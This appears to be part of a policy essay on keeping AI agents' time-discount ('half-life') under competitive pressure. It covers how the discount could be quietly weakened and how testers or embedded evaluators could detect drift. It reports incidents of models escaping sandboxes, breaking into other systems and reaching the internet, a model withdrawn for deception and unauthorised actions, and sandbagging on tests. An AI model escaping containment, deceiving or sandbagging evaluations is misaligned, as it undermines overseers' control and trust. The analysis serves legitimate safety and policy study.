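For a deliberate discount, s represents how short a half-life the developer chooses, and μ is high when weakening the discount would gain the developer little. This is roughly true of today's routine jobs, since an agent with a half-life of a day can do an afternoon's work almost as well as a patient one. For work that takes months to produce results, removing the discount gains a developer a great deal, so μ is low. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for developers to take no precautions. Developers might therefore keep a discount for years while it puts them at little disadvantage,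 then drop it when agents start to do longer-term work.

The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one prize, while real developers sell new products every few months, several can survive, and they can respond to each other's restraint. But the model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. A developer that underestimates the risk from a longer half-life would cut its precautions further than the model predicts.

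### Firms and states

Rival firms probably have moderate enmity, since a competitor's safe and useful AI would be bad for business but not catastrophic. Rival states may be fewer but more hostile. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the table, two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 are about as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.5, so bitter enmity between states could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

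Firms publish test scores and sell their AI systems, so they know a fair amount about each other's capabilities. States may know less. In the model, ignorance reduces the danger, but a real government that knows little about its rival might assume the worst and cut its precautions.

The two races also affect each other. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI thinks states have a growing interest in the most powerful systems for national security reasons. A government that depends on a domestic developer's agents would be reluctant to enforce a discount that made them worse than a foreign rival's.

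### How an agent could become more patient without an announcement

The simplest way to weaken the discount is to raise the discount factor, γ, in the training settings. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 per turn makes the half-life about five times as long. A developer could also leave γ alone and redefine a step. If a step changes from one message to a batch of ten, the half-life in messages becomes ten times as long, although the published discount factor stays the same.

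A developer could also train the finished agent further on longer tasks and reward it only at the end of each one. The agent might then learn to keep working for a late reward, even though nobody had changed the discount.

Choosing between models can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates whose half-lives vary by about 20% around the intended value, and releases the one that scores best on long tasks. If the best scorer is always the most patient candidate, and the next generation starts from its half-life, the half-life grows by about 36% per generation. A half-life of 1.8 days would grow to more than 8 days after five generations.

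Customers can work around the discount themselves. They can prompt the agent to weigh the future more heavily, and their software can restart an agent whenever it reaches a hard deadline. If the software saves the agent's notes, a chain of short-lived agents can carry out a long plan, even though each is as short-sighted as the developer says. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model or steer it toward patience, and the developer can't undo the change.

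An engineer who raises γ while the company still advertises the old half-life knows about the mismatch, and colleagues can find the change in the training records. But engineers who pick the best-performing agent each time may end up with more patient agents without ever discussing patience. This drift is probably more likely than a secret decision because it doesn't require anyone to lie.

Existing company rules could easily miss a gradual loss of the discount. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy only as a research category, with no capability threshold of its own. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. A series of small updates, each making the model slightly more patient, might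 never trigger a new review. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What an outside tester could detect

A tester with ordinary customer access could offer the agent a choice between a reward now and a larger one later. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days should demand twice as much for waiting 1.8 days. If the developer had raised the half-life to 9 days, the agent would accept 15% more for the same wait. The tester could easily see a change that large, provided the agent treated the offer as a real reward and behaved the same way at work.

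Drift is harder to catch. If each release raises the half-life by 10%, the extra reward the agent requires to wait 1.8 days falls from 100% to about 88% after the first release, which a tester might dismiss as noise. After ten releases the half-life is 4.7 days, and half a year contains 39 half-lives instead of 100. To catch this, the tester would have to compare every new version with the original rather than with the previous one.

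Varying the date of the reward on real tasks would be a better test than asking questions about money, but it could still fail if the agent recognised the test and behaved differently than under real conditions, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's activations while it runs and intervening if its treatment of time drifts, but a tester would need access to the weights to do this.

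Someone inside the company could read the training settings, but they would still need the behavioural tests, because a low γ in training doesn't guarantee an impatient agent. Neither check would show what a customer's own software does with the agent after the sale.

### Limits that developers have loosened

The best available evidence on whether a discount would last is how developers have treated other safety limits that cost them something.

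OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in a given area if a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

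These restrictions are real, but a similar clause would work poorly for a discount because OpenAI could rarely confirm that a rival had secretly made its agent more patient. It would see only that the rival was winning contracts for long projects. Without that confirmation, the clause would not allow OpenAI to loosen its own discount openly, but OpenAI would have a strong incentive to do it quietly.

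Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company made that commitment in the first published framework of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

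The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore loosened the limit because it expected competition to make the limit harmful, before competition had done so. A developer with a discount might likewise weaken it well before losing any customers.

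People disagree about whether this broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's defence of the change, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on those commitments, so abandoning them makes later promises harder to trust, although Anthropic was right to be open about it. A developer that reserved the right to revise its discount's half-life could likewise lose credibility by doing so.

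All of these changes were public. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July and lists the dates in a changelog. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. So developers do sometimes weaken limits openly, but we can infer very little from this about how often they do so in secret, because outsiders would not know about a change that stayed secret.

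### Limits that developers have kept

Developers also accepted some expensive limits in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. Extra monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

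On 20 September, another model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the rest of the month. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

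OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and more likely to act without permission. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the decision and suggested that Anthropic then had a clear enough lead to hold back its own best models too. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. This fits the race model, in which a larger lead allows more caution, but Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons.

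In April, Anthropic also limited access to a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations at first so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. Thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

The companies announced all of these measures, and some clearly cost money. But a discount would be harder to keep than most of them. The pauses lasted only weeks, and two of them followed embarrassing incidents. Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra was partly ordinary quality control, since customers don't want an agent that misreports what it did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A discount would make the product worse every day, and if it prevented a disaster, nobody would see that it had.

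OpenAI's ban on internet access during training is a better sign that a limit can last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether cutting AI data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes how OpenAI reduced that burden by building a large indexed store of web pages for its models to use instead. OpenAI also wasn't acting entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced the policy. Approval feedback might similarly reduce the burden of a discount, because the better it worked, the less a developer would gain by making the agent patient.

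### Evaluators inside the companies

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the access of an employee;
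- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

Embedded evaluators would help most with keeping a discount in place. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it claims to. An evaluator with that access could read γ in the settings, see which long tasks the company used in later training, and ask why it chose one candidate over another. The waiting period would give evaluators time to compare a new model's patience with the original's.

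Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for training that departs from its published constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. If a constitution specified a half-life, a search like this might catch training that departed from it, even if no person had noticed.

Evaluators may get less access in practice. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee sees, partly to protect intellectual property. A company might want to protect its discount factor too. Anthropic's policy already allows it to remove sensitive details about its training methods from the public version of its risk reports.

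An outside reviewer can accept a company's conclusion while doubting the argument for it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Checking whether an agent still had its advertised half-life would be easier in one respect, because a training setting is a number in a file. But an evaluator might still doubt the company's account of what the agent had learned.

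The public also has to take some of the evaluators' findings on trust. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk were redacted, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

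### The case against the rules

Some critics think rules like Amodei's are too weak. Thezvi argues that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and that required tests achieve little if a bad result has no consequences. A developer might meet a rule on half-lives in the same way, by testing a bare model in the approved way and then selling it with software that makes it act patiently. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, thinks the deeper problem is the companies' culture. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, rather than slow its development.

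Others think the rules go too far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The accusation has a reasonable argument behind it, since resident evaluators and a two-month wait would burden a small company much more than a large one, so the rules might protect the leaders from competition. Under Anthropic's own policy, regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, but an exemption would let a small developer sell patient agents while its larger rivals couldn't.

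A rule about discounting could also be badly designed. Nobody knows how fast a takeover could be, so a legal limit of nine days on the half-life might be useless within a few years, or it might keep agents out of drug development and infrastructure when close monitoring would have been enough. Regulators would have to revise the limit often, and companies would lobby for a longer one each time.

### Agreement between rivals

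An agreement among developers would reduce the incentive to drop the discount, because a developer loses less business if its rivals' agents are equally impatient. Anthropic's policy already contains commitments that apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. A developer could promise a short half-life on the same terms. It would then need a way to check its rivals' agents, and the first developer to suspect cheating would have an excuse to withdraw.

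OpenAI wants common standards for a similar reason, so that companies that take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage. It proposes basing capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity would be little use for policing a discount, because two models could predict text equally well but value next year's rewards very differently. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

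Agreement between states would be harder still. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and notes that the two countries have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can help after something goes wrong, but it can't verify a limit on half-lives. Inspecting data centres from outside wouldn't verify one either, because patient and impatient agents run on the same chips in the same data centres. Each state would have to let foreign inspectors examine how its most valuable models were trained, and those inspectors might learn enough to copy the models.
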